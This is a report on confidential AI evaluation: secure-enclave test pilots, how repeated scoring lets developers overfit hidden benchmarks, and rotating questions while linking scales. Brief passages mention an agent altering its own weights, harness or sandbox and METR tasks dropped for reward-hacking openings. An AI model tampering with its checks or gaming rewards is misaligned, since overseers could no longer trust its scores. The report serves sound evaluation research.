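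Trask and colleagues deal with this by having both sides approve the code before it runs. They use PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Each side can first provide a mock version of its material, with invented contents in the right format, so that the other can write and debug its part of the test. Each then uploads its real material and its code, reviews the other's code, and sends its approval to the enclave, which runs nothing until it has both approvals. The side that starts and pays for the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege.

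Sometimes the code itself contains trade secrets, such as how the model is put together. The developer can black out those parts before the tester sees the code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The tester then knows that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing exactly what it computes.

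The two sides also have to agree on what leaves the enclave and who receives it. A model's answers often repeat much of the question, so sending them to the developer would reveal much of the test. The design by Schnabl and colleagues releases one overall result. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. Someone who doubts the score can check that it came from that model, code and set of questions without seeing any of them.

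### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined tried out the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used only public material, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and a five-row sample of the CAMEL-bio dataset stood in for the institute's questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

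Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code for a five-item test. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and they asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

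The first trial with real secrets on both sides came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave. The test was "double-blind" in that the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

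The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test, with prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical and biological weapons. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

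| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unused AILuminate prompts; a private Singapore set |
| AI chip | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100 |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services |
| Code | Open to both sides | Partly hidden from the tester |

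The pilot's technical report gives no scores, so readers cannot use it to compare Gemini's safety with that of other models. It does show that a large developer was willing to put commercially valuable weights in an enclave with another organisation's unused questions, which the 2024 trial could not show.

The protection was weaker than the full design. Gemini normally runs on Google's own software, and Trask and colleagues judged it too much work to rebuild the system from open-source parts. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and the enclave couldn't check all of it against the list of permitted functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds because Google's private signing keys go into each one. Google's own services also signed and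 verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more together than separately. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company having no reason to conspire against the customer, but here the cloud company, Google, was also the developer from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Google supplied the machine, the operating system, the uninspected code and the check on all of them. The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as a prompt ending up in a log and later in a training set, but much less well against a developer determined to cheat, though nothing suggests that Google tried.

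A later trial could fix part of this by using a cloud neither side owns, as the 2024 trial did, and by letting the tester verify the chip's signature directly. Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's computers and rely on the enclave to protect them.

### Speed and size

Both trial reports put the computing overhead of an enclave on NVIDIA's H100 chip at under 5%, but neither team measured it. The 2026 report takes the figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA.

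Rajore and colleagues measured the slowdown on an H100, using ten samples for each model. The enclave slowed the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, or weights, by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds per sample. It slowed BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, by about 18%. The sample is tiny, but it supports NVIDIA's figure for larger models.

The main alternative is secure multi-party computation, in which the developer's and the tester's computers exchange scrambled messages to compute the result together. Neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer, but the method is far slower. In the same experiments, Llama 2 took about 12.3 seconds per sample with this method, some 230 times as long as in an ordinary run. A test with 5,153 samples would have required the computers to exchange about 199 terabytes of data.

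Some enclaves are also slow. Schnabl and colleagues built theirs on Amazon processors without a graphics chip, and it produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Limited memory forced them to compress the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the graphics chip got 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression and to a shorter limit on the length of text the model could handle. A loss of that size could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models, so a fair comparison needs an enclave that can hold each model in its normal form.

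That is difficult for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The H100 used in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill at least 13 such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current enclaves don't yet support workloads spread over several graphics chips, though NVIDIA has suggested that its next generation will. The chips would have to encrypt the data they exchange, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines.

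### Exposure before and outside the enclave

An enclave protects questions only during runs inside it. If a tester previously sent the same questions through an ordinary API, the developer may still have them. AVERI's use of untouched reserve prompts was therefore as important to the pilot as the hardware. Moving ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks into an enclave now would stop further exposure, but it wouldn't make them fully private again.

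A comparison between firms also needs every firm to take part. If one developer agrees to use an enclave and another refuses, sending the same questions to the second developer's API would reveal them only to the firm that refused. The tester could instead draw two random sets from one pool and use the second for API runs, but this requires writing more questions and adds some chance variation to the comparison.

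A government body may find it easier to get many firms to cooperate. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study how to test AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

Hiding the weights also means the tester can't tell from a fingerprint whether the developer has loaded the same model that it sells. The o3 results on ARC-AGI-1 show how much this can matter. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the commercial service in an enclave as well, so that customers could check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one that was tested.

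Some companies are already moving in this direction to protect their customers' privacy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets anyone verify which versions of the model, software and standing instructions Microsoft has approved. Anthropic has published a similar technical approach to private use of its models. If such services became common, a tester could use one like any other customer, without a special agreement for each test.

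Attestation establishes which program ran on which data, but not whether the questions measure anything useful. Someone has to determine that before the questions go into the enclave. An enclave also does not prevent test-targeted training, and a wrong answer key produces the same wrong score inside an enclave as outside it.

### Tests that need tools and networks

AILuminate suits an enclave well because each item consists of one text input and one text output. Many current tests instead have models act as agents that use tools to complete a task in many steps. As OpenAI explains, the result then depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed actions. The harness and tools would have to run inside the enclave, or at least without revealing the questions.

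This looks feasible for self-contained tasks. A tester could load a software project, a terminal and the checking program into the enclave with no outside connection, which would also stop a model from looking up the answer online. But an agent writes and runs new code as it works, which neither side can approve in advance. The enclave would need an inner sandbox to confine that code, and the two sides would have to inspect the sandbox instead. Schnabl and colleagues already run the model and the test code in a sandbox so that neither can tamper with the rest of the enclave.

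Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that fingerprints software when the software loads. They speculate that it could also catch an agent that tries to change its own weights, harness or sandbox, because the fingerprints would no longer match and the machine would halt. That doesn't follow from their design, because detecting a change as it happens would require continuous monitoring of the running software. They themselves warn elsewhere that an administrator with access could change the code after the enclave has signed its report.

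Agentic tests also use a lot of computing. OpenAI cites a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A model confined to a small enclave might score worse than it would on its developer's servers only because the tester couldn't let it run as long.

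Tasks that need the live internet are the hardest to protect. A search query can contain much of the question, and the search company receives it in readable form. If the developer runs the search tool, it receives the query, which the enclave was supposed to prevent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) finds that outside tools and storage are generally outside the protected boundary or only partly within it, and that no established system yet covers an agent from end to end. A tester could copy the necessary web pages into the enclave beforehand, which works if the tester can predict which pages a capable agent will look for.

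## How repeated scoring gives a hidden test away

Even the strictest enclave has to release a score, and every score reveals a little about the hidden questions. One score is almost useless to a developer, but a developer who gets scores for many versions of a model can keep the changes that raise the score and gradually fit the model to the test, which is called adaptive overfitting.

### The best of 27 equal versions

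Suppose a developer has 27 equally able versions of a model, and a tester scores each on a hidden test of 600 questions. If each version can solve 60% of such questions, its score will typically differ from 60% by about two percentage points, because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Statisticians call this typical difference the standard error.

If the versions' random errors are independent, the best of the 27 will on average score about two standard errors too high, or 64%. A developer that publishes only that score gains four points over a rival with an equally good model that submitted once. On the 100-question test in the earlier example, the same choice added about ten points.

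The real gain is smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. When the errors of any two versions have correlation *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, rather than the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the four-point gain to about 2.5 points. Versions of a single language model are probably more alike than those classifiers, so the gain could be even smaller.

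Real versions also differ in ability, so the highest score tends to belong to a better model. That score still overstates the model's ability on average, because luck probably helped raise it. This is known as the winner's curse.

### Fixed versions and adaptive ones

If a developer fixes *k* versions before seeing any scores, the largest error among them grows roughly like √((log *k*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. Testing 729 versions instead of 27 makes the error only about 1.4 times as large.

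The error can grow much faster if the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next. In the worst case it grows like √(*k*/*n*), so going from 27 versions to 729 makes it more than five times as large.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits repeated scoring. An attacker submits many lists of random answers to a set of yes/no questions and discards the lists that score below 50%. For each question, the attacker then takes the majority answer among the remaining lists. Each of these lists matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. On a test of 1,000 questions, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random lists would score about 55%, while the majority vote would score about 71%. On new questions, the vote would be right only half the time.

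A Kaggle contestant could try this because they have the questions. A developer can't if the test is fully hidden, but it can do something similar by combining the versions of its model that scored well.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed overfitting to a holdout set using pure noise. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin flip, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst picked 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh data. A tester can limit this kind of overfitting by releasing less information.

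Their solution, the reusable holdout, places an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the hidden data:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, which the analyst could already calculate. Random noise blurs the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
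4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns little about the hidden data unless a model has overfitted to the training set. With a threshold of four points, the method prevented overfitting to the holdout in the noise experiment. Someone testing language models could do the same with a public set and a matched private set, confirming a developer's public score whenever the private score was close to it.

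The disadvantage is that an answer can be about four points off, more than the gap between many leading models. The formal guarantee also requires more than eight million test items to answer 100 queries to within four points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. But Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the values in their proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000.

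Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a contestant's best score so far and changes it only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. With a margin of one point, submissions that score 61.2, 61.9, 60.5 and 62.8 would appear as 61, 61, 61 and 63. The contestant can't tell that the second submission did slightly better than the first, and so can't exploit small fluctuations.

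The Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, apart from a small correction, however cleverly a contestant chooses submissions. Blum and Hardt also devised a version that sets its own margin from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. When they ran it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's, with a few small changes in the top ten. This version also resisted a form of the majority-vote attack that badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard.

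The Ladder has weaknesses that matter for AI testing. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, and a large company could easily submit through several. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting when the test is small, and several of the hidden sets described earlier have 120 items or fewer. The Ladder also never shows that a new model is worse than the previous one, which doesn't matter in a contest for the best entry but is information people need when comparing AI models.

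### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the prompts, so it has no fixed questions. The site turns their votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, leaving out ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's practices gave a few large companies an advantage, even though the site receives new prompts every day, which should make it hard to overfit. They drew on records of about two million votes and 243 models. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

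*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model in Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, see the ratings and make only one version public. It counted 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Including the site's separate leaderboard for vision, Meta had 43. The paper's conference version says that one provider tested 27 versions privately and then released a model that ranked second.

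It's unclear how much this raised the ratings. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in another they report about 50 points from testing twenty. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

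That is about what luck alone would produce. After 3,000 votes, a rating is typically off by about six points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high if the errors were independent. The gain can be much larger if voters prefer some variants to others, but then part of it is real, because voters like the chosen model better.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that this difference is within the margin of error. But that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which rating to publish will choose the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance.

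In its first response, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the paper's point. The company can choose which model to release after seeing all the ratings, so the published score is still the result of a selection.

The paper's other main complaint is that companies received unequal amounts of data. Companies that serve their own models receive the prompts that visitors send to them, and the site showed some companies' models much more often than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful for preparing a model because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

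To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Training targeted at a test in this way can add to whatever a company gains by choosing among versions. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, scored ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's rankings, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The experiment makes a real advantage on the site likely but doesn't show how large it would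 be.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it also argued that helping companies find the version people prefer is a good thing. That is a reasonable defence of the service as a way to improve products, but it doesn't make the leaderboard fair to a company that entered one version and had to compete with the best of 27.

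LMArena (2025) revised its rules in May 2025 to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena marks its score "provisional" until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard.

New votes reduce the effect of luck. But if the site keeps the old votes in the average, a model with 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after it still has about 60% of its original lucky error. The rule also doesn't cover a company that tests ten variants at once, or dozens one after another. The May rules include neither of the changes Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to make, which were to publish every result permanently and to set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time.

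Running the winning model again on the same hidden questions would repeat most of its luck, so the tester needs new questions to correct the model's score.

### Evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet

Heavy reuse has led to less overfitting on older tests than the worst-case theory suggests. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting on Kaggle, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Several of the contests that were exceptions had only 90 to 209 items in one portion of the test. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable at all.

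Individual teams can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data in which the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The private portion kept this tuning from winning the contest.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been using to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

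But the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Overfitting should have made newer models' gains shrink on the new test, because those models had more chance to adapt to the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

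Similarity between models helps explain why reuse did so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest it also helped that researchers often check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, which is in effect the Ladder's rule.

The size of the test matters too. The ImageNet set that researchers reused had 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without assuming the models are similar, researchers could score about 257,000 models fixed in advance on a set that size, with a 95% chance that every score would be within one point of its true value.

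### Why leading AI models may differ

Many hidden tests for language models are far smaller. Scores on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks have a standard error of about 4.6 points, as noted earlier, so choosing the highest-scoring of even a few versions can noticeably raise the reported score.

Some developers may also use a test far more than others. In the ImageNet study, newer models had more chances to adapt, but there's no sign that any one group had far more access to the test than its competitors. On Chatbot Arena, one company tried 27 versions while others tried one. As with leaked questions, an advantage that only one company has can reverse the order of two close competitors.

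Software can now search through many prompts for the one that gets the best score from a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven open-weights models on mathematics and law questions. When the same questions were used to choose the best prompt and to score it, the reported scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value.

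This overstates the winner's curse, because the reference is close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts. A prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so much of the difference may be because the best prompt really is better than the average one. The study also tested choosing the prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, which gives a better estimate. The results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the prompt was chosen and scored on the same questions. That difference is similar to the small effects on Kaggle, though it could still decide a close comparison.

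The danger is smaller when a tester scores only released models. A company that releases five models a year gets only five scores to adapt to. The danger is greatest when developers can get private scores before release, or when they hold the questions. OpenAI can score as many versions as it likes on the FrontierMath problems it owns, and no tester would know how many it had tried.

### Rules for scoring a hidden test

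The simplest rule is to limit submissions. The table shows how many points a developer gains by publishing the best score from several equally capable versions when each score has a standard error of two points.

| Versions tested | Gain with independent errors, in points | Gain with a correlation of 0.6, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
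| 50 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a limit of ten gives much less protection than a limit of three. The limit has to apply to the company, including any partners that submit on its behalf, rather than to each account.

A tester can also ask the developer to register one version for the leaderboard before seeing any scores. The developer may then test other versions, but can't swap in one that scores well. This removes the gain from choosing among versions, provided that earlier scores on the same test didn't shape the registered version. If the test runs in a secure enclave, the model's fingerprint would reveal a substitution.

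If the developer needs scores to choose a version, the tester can use one set of hidden questions for those scores and another for the published result, as Kaggle does. This requires more questions, and the second set loses its value if the developer sees the result and starts again.

Rounded scores reveal less to a developer, but the rounding has to be substantial. Blum and Hardt show that their attack still works if the tester rounds to steps of 1/√*n* or finer, where *n* is the number of questions. For 600 questions that is about four percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages offers little protection. Wider steps would make many leading models look tied, though on a test of that size their order is often uncertain anyway. The tester should also avoid telling developers which questions a model got right, since that reveals far more than the total. Truong and colleagues use economic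 theory to argue for some randomness in scoring. A tester could add it by drawing different questions from a hidden pool for each run, but this makes each comparison less precise.

Finally, the tester can publish every run. If readers see that a company tested 27 versions and that most scored around 60%, they will know how to interpret a best score of 64%. Companies may not want to reveal unreleased products, but the tester could list those runs under the company's name without identifying the models.

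## Replacing questions while keeping one scale

Limits on repeated scoring make a hidden test last longer, but not indefinitely. Each test of a model through an API sends the questions to a developer's servers again, and each score gives developers a little more to adapt to. Testers can respond with rotation, which means gradually replacing a test's questions with new ones. However, a score on the new questions may not mean the same as an equal score on the old ones.

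### The working life of a test question

In a rotation, the tester writes a batch of questions, holds it back, uses it to score models, then retires it and replaces it with the next batch. AILuminate's reserve prompts were held back until AVERI took some of them for its enclave test of Gemini.

Exposure matters more than age in deciding when to retire a question. A question sent to ten developers last week may already be in the logs of all ten, while a two-year-old question that has never left the tester's own computer is still as good as when it was written. Under the strictest rule, the tester would give each question to every firm's current model at about the same time and then retire it, so that no firm's next model would be tested on a question its developer had already received. Few testers can write new questions fast enough to do this, so most keep each question for several rounds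 and accept some exposure.

Testers also retire questions that have become too easy. Once the best models solve nearly all of a test, it is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish between them, even if none of its questions have leaked.

### Where the new questions come from

LiveBench is a benchmark that covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and several other skills. Its makers base the questions on recent competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and a program can check every answer. According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), they replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole set turns over roughly every six months.

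The first updates were slower and less even than that. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that the first update added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132, all in mathematics. At that pace, replacing every question would take between seven and eight months, and questions in the other subjects would not be replaced until later updates.

Replacing a sixth of the questions each month also leaves many older ones in use. LiveBench publishes its data, so if a developer stopped collecting training data three months before a test, about half of the questions could already have been in that data. Two models tested three months apart would share only about half their questions, unless the tester reran the older model.

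LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench takes repair jobs from real software projects. Both attach a date to each question, and testers score a model only on questions that appeared after its training data ended. To compare two models, testers have to use questions newer than both cut-off dates. If one model's data ends in January and the other's in June, the comparison starts with questions from July.

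Outsiders often can't check those cut-off dates. Some developers don't publish one, and a published date may cover only the first stage of training, while later tuning used newer material. The tester can use the model's release date instead, which is public and safe as long as the developer doesn't update the model afterwards. But then no question is eligible on release day. If 50 new questions appear each month, the tester has to wait two months for a set of 100. Even with 100 questions, a model that solves half will typically score five points too high or too low.

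A question's own date can also be misleading. A contest problem from July may closely resemble one from five years ago, and one software project may have fixed a bug long before anyone reported the same bug in another.

MathArena, a public leaderboard, tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Testers don't have to produce their own questions, because the competition's experts write and check the problems and keep them secret until the day. If testers run every model within hours, developers have almost no time to train on the problems. But the sets are small. With 30 problems, a model that can solve half of such problems will typically score about nine percentage points too high or too low, depending on which problems came up. Running it several times on the same 30 doesn't remove that error.

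Timing also affects which firms can take part. If a firm releases a model a week after a competition, the solutions are already online. There may then be no competition on which its model and a rival's can both be tested cleanly until the next one is held.

The easiest way to write new questions is from a template. A tester might write, "A tank holds *a* litres and drains at *b* litres a minute. After how many minutes are *c* litres left?" A program can then fill in the numbers and work out the answer, (*a* − *c*)/*b*, as many times as the tester likes. Memorising the answer to one version does not help a model with the next. But a developer who guesses the template can generate practice questions just as easily, and a leaked template exposes every question the tester will make from it. Awkward numbers can also make one version harder than another. Some automated methods change more than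 the numbers. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes LatestEval, which generates whole test sets from recent texts.

Like a matched hidden set, new questions that resemble the old ones give little protection against training aimed at the test. A tester could change the style of the questions, but that would weaken the basis for comparing this year's scores with last year's.

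### The Rasch model

Suppose one model scored 60% on last year's questions and a rival scores 50% on this year's. Nobody can say which is better without knowing how much harder the new questions are. The Rasch model, the exam formula behind CAISI's combined ability score, separates a model's ability θ from a question's difficulty δ. In full, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

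The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of difficulty divides them by e (about 2.72).

Suppose last year's questions have difficulty 0 and this year's have difficulty 1. A model that solves 60% of the old questions has odds of 1.5, so its ability is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. The new questions are one unit harder, which divides its odds by e (about 2.72) to give about 0.55, so it solves about 36% of them. A rival that solves half of the new questions has an ability equal to their difficulty, 1.0, so it is the stronger model even though its score of 50% is lower than the first model's 60% on the old questions.

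| | Ability | Old questions (difficulty 0) | New questions (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.405 | 60% | 36% |
| Rival | 1.0 | 73% | 50% |

The gap between the two models' abilities stays at about 0.6 whichever questions the tester uses, so the tester can replace old questions with new ones. Differences in percentage scores, however, depend on how hard the questions are. On very hard questions, of difficulty 4, the models would score about 3% and 5%, and a reader might think them nearly equal.

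The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If the new set has a larger share of coding questions, a model that is unusually good at coding will appear to have improved, and adjusting for average difficulty will not correct that.

### Linking an old set to a new one

The example took the difficulties as given, but a tester has to estimate them from the models' results. Those results determine only differences among abilities and difficulties, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An analysis of this year's results alone therefore has an arbitrary zero point. To compare this year's abilities with last year's, the tester has to find the shift between the two scales, a step called linking.

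One method keeps some of the old questions in the new set. Suppose a model solves 73% of these shared questions and 50% of the new ones. Its log-odds of a correct answer are 1.0 on the shared questions and 0 on the new ones, so the new questions are 1.0 harder. The tester already knows that the shared questions have difficulty 0 on the old scale, so the new ones have difficulty 1.0. The tester can then place every model that took the new test on the old scale.

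The shared questions have been in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If the rival has memorised a fifth of them, it will score 78% on them, and the new questions will look 1.29 harder instead of 1.0. Every model that took the new test, including those that have memorised nothing, will then be rated 0.29 too high in ability, which is equivalent to about seven percentage points near the middle of the scale. This year's models will still be spaced correctly relative to one another, but they will all look too strong compared with last year's.

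Using several models to link the old and new questions reduces the effect of a leak to any one model. The tester can also check each shared question and drop any that has become much easier relative to the rest. This check fails if most of the shared questions leaked at the same time, because they then become easier together, and the results look the same as if the new questions were harder.

In the second method, the tester runs old models on the new questions. The first model, with its known ability of 0.405, solves 36% of the new set, which again puts the difficulty at 1.0. The two sets need not share any questions, so the tester can retire a leaked set completely.

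A leak from the old test can still distort the new scale. If the first model had memorised a fifth of last year's test, it would have scored 68%, and the tester would have recorded its ability as 0.75. The tester would then use the model's 36% score on the new questions to set their difficulty at 1.35, and would overestimate every newer model's ability by 0.35.

Outsiders also can't run a closed model once its developer withdraws it. If the developer changes a model but keeps its name, the tester may unknowingly link the old and new sets through a different model. The fewer old models remain, the more the link depends on their particular strengths and weaknesses. A tester can guard against this by storing copies of several open-weights models and running them on every new set. These models need to be strong enough to solve some of the questions, because a score of zero doesn't show how hard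 the set is for a model.

Errors also build up over a chain of links. If each new set is linked only to the previous one, and each link is typically off by 0.1, after nine links the scale will typically be off by about 0.3.

### METR's change of tasks in January 2026

METR uses human working time to hold its scale in place. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian write METR's formula for each AI model as

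log(odds of success) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, and α and β are numbers fitted to that model's results. The model's time horizon is the value of *t* at which its odds are even. The formula resembles the Rasch model, but human time supplies the difficulty and each AI model has its own slope β. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models, which is closer to Rasch, predicted results on withheld data better on all but one of 12 measures.

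If the time a task takes humans perfectly predicted its difficulty for AI, linking would be unnecessary. METR would already know the difficulty of any new task, and a model's horizon would stay the same, apart from chance, whichever tasks METR used.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 update that enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. Of the 155 tasks it kept, METR changed the definitions of 40 and only the human completion times of another 13, so 115 kept their original definitions. The new tasks came from an existing METR collection and had passed METR's quality checks since the first study. The removed or altered tasks generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

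METR then re-scored 14 of the 33 models that had estimates on the old suite. It left out some that were too weak to affect the trend, some that would have needed major changes to their supporting software, and some that were no longer publicly available. It had run two models on the new tasks shortly before they were withdrawn. For seven models it lists both estimates:

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
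|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed greatly. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one.

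METR changed its testing software at the same time, which could have caused some of these shifts, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, though much of this may be chance. Only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant difference in success rate, and both did better with the old software. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both versions, the horizons were almost the same. It concluded that the change of tasks and random noise explained most of the shifts, and that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

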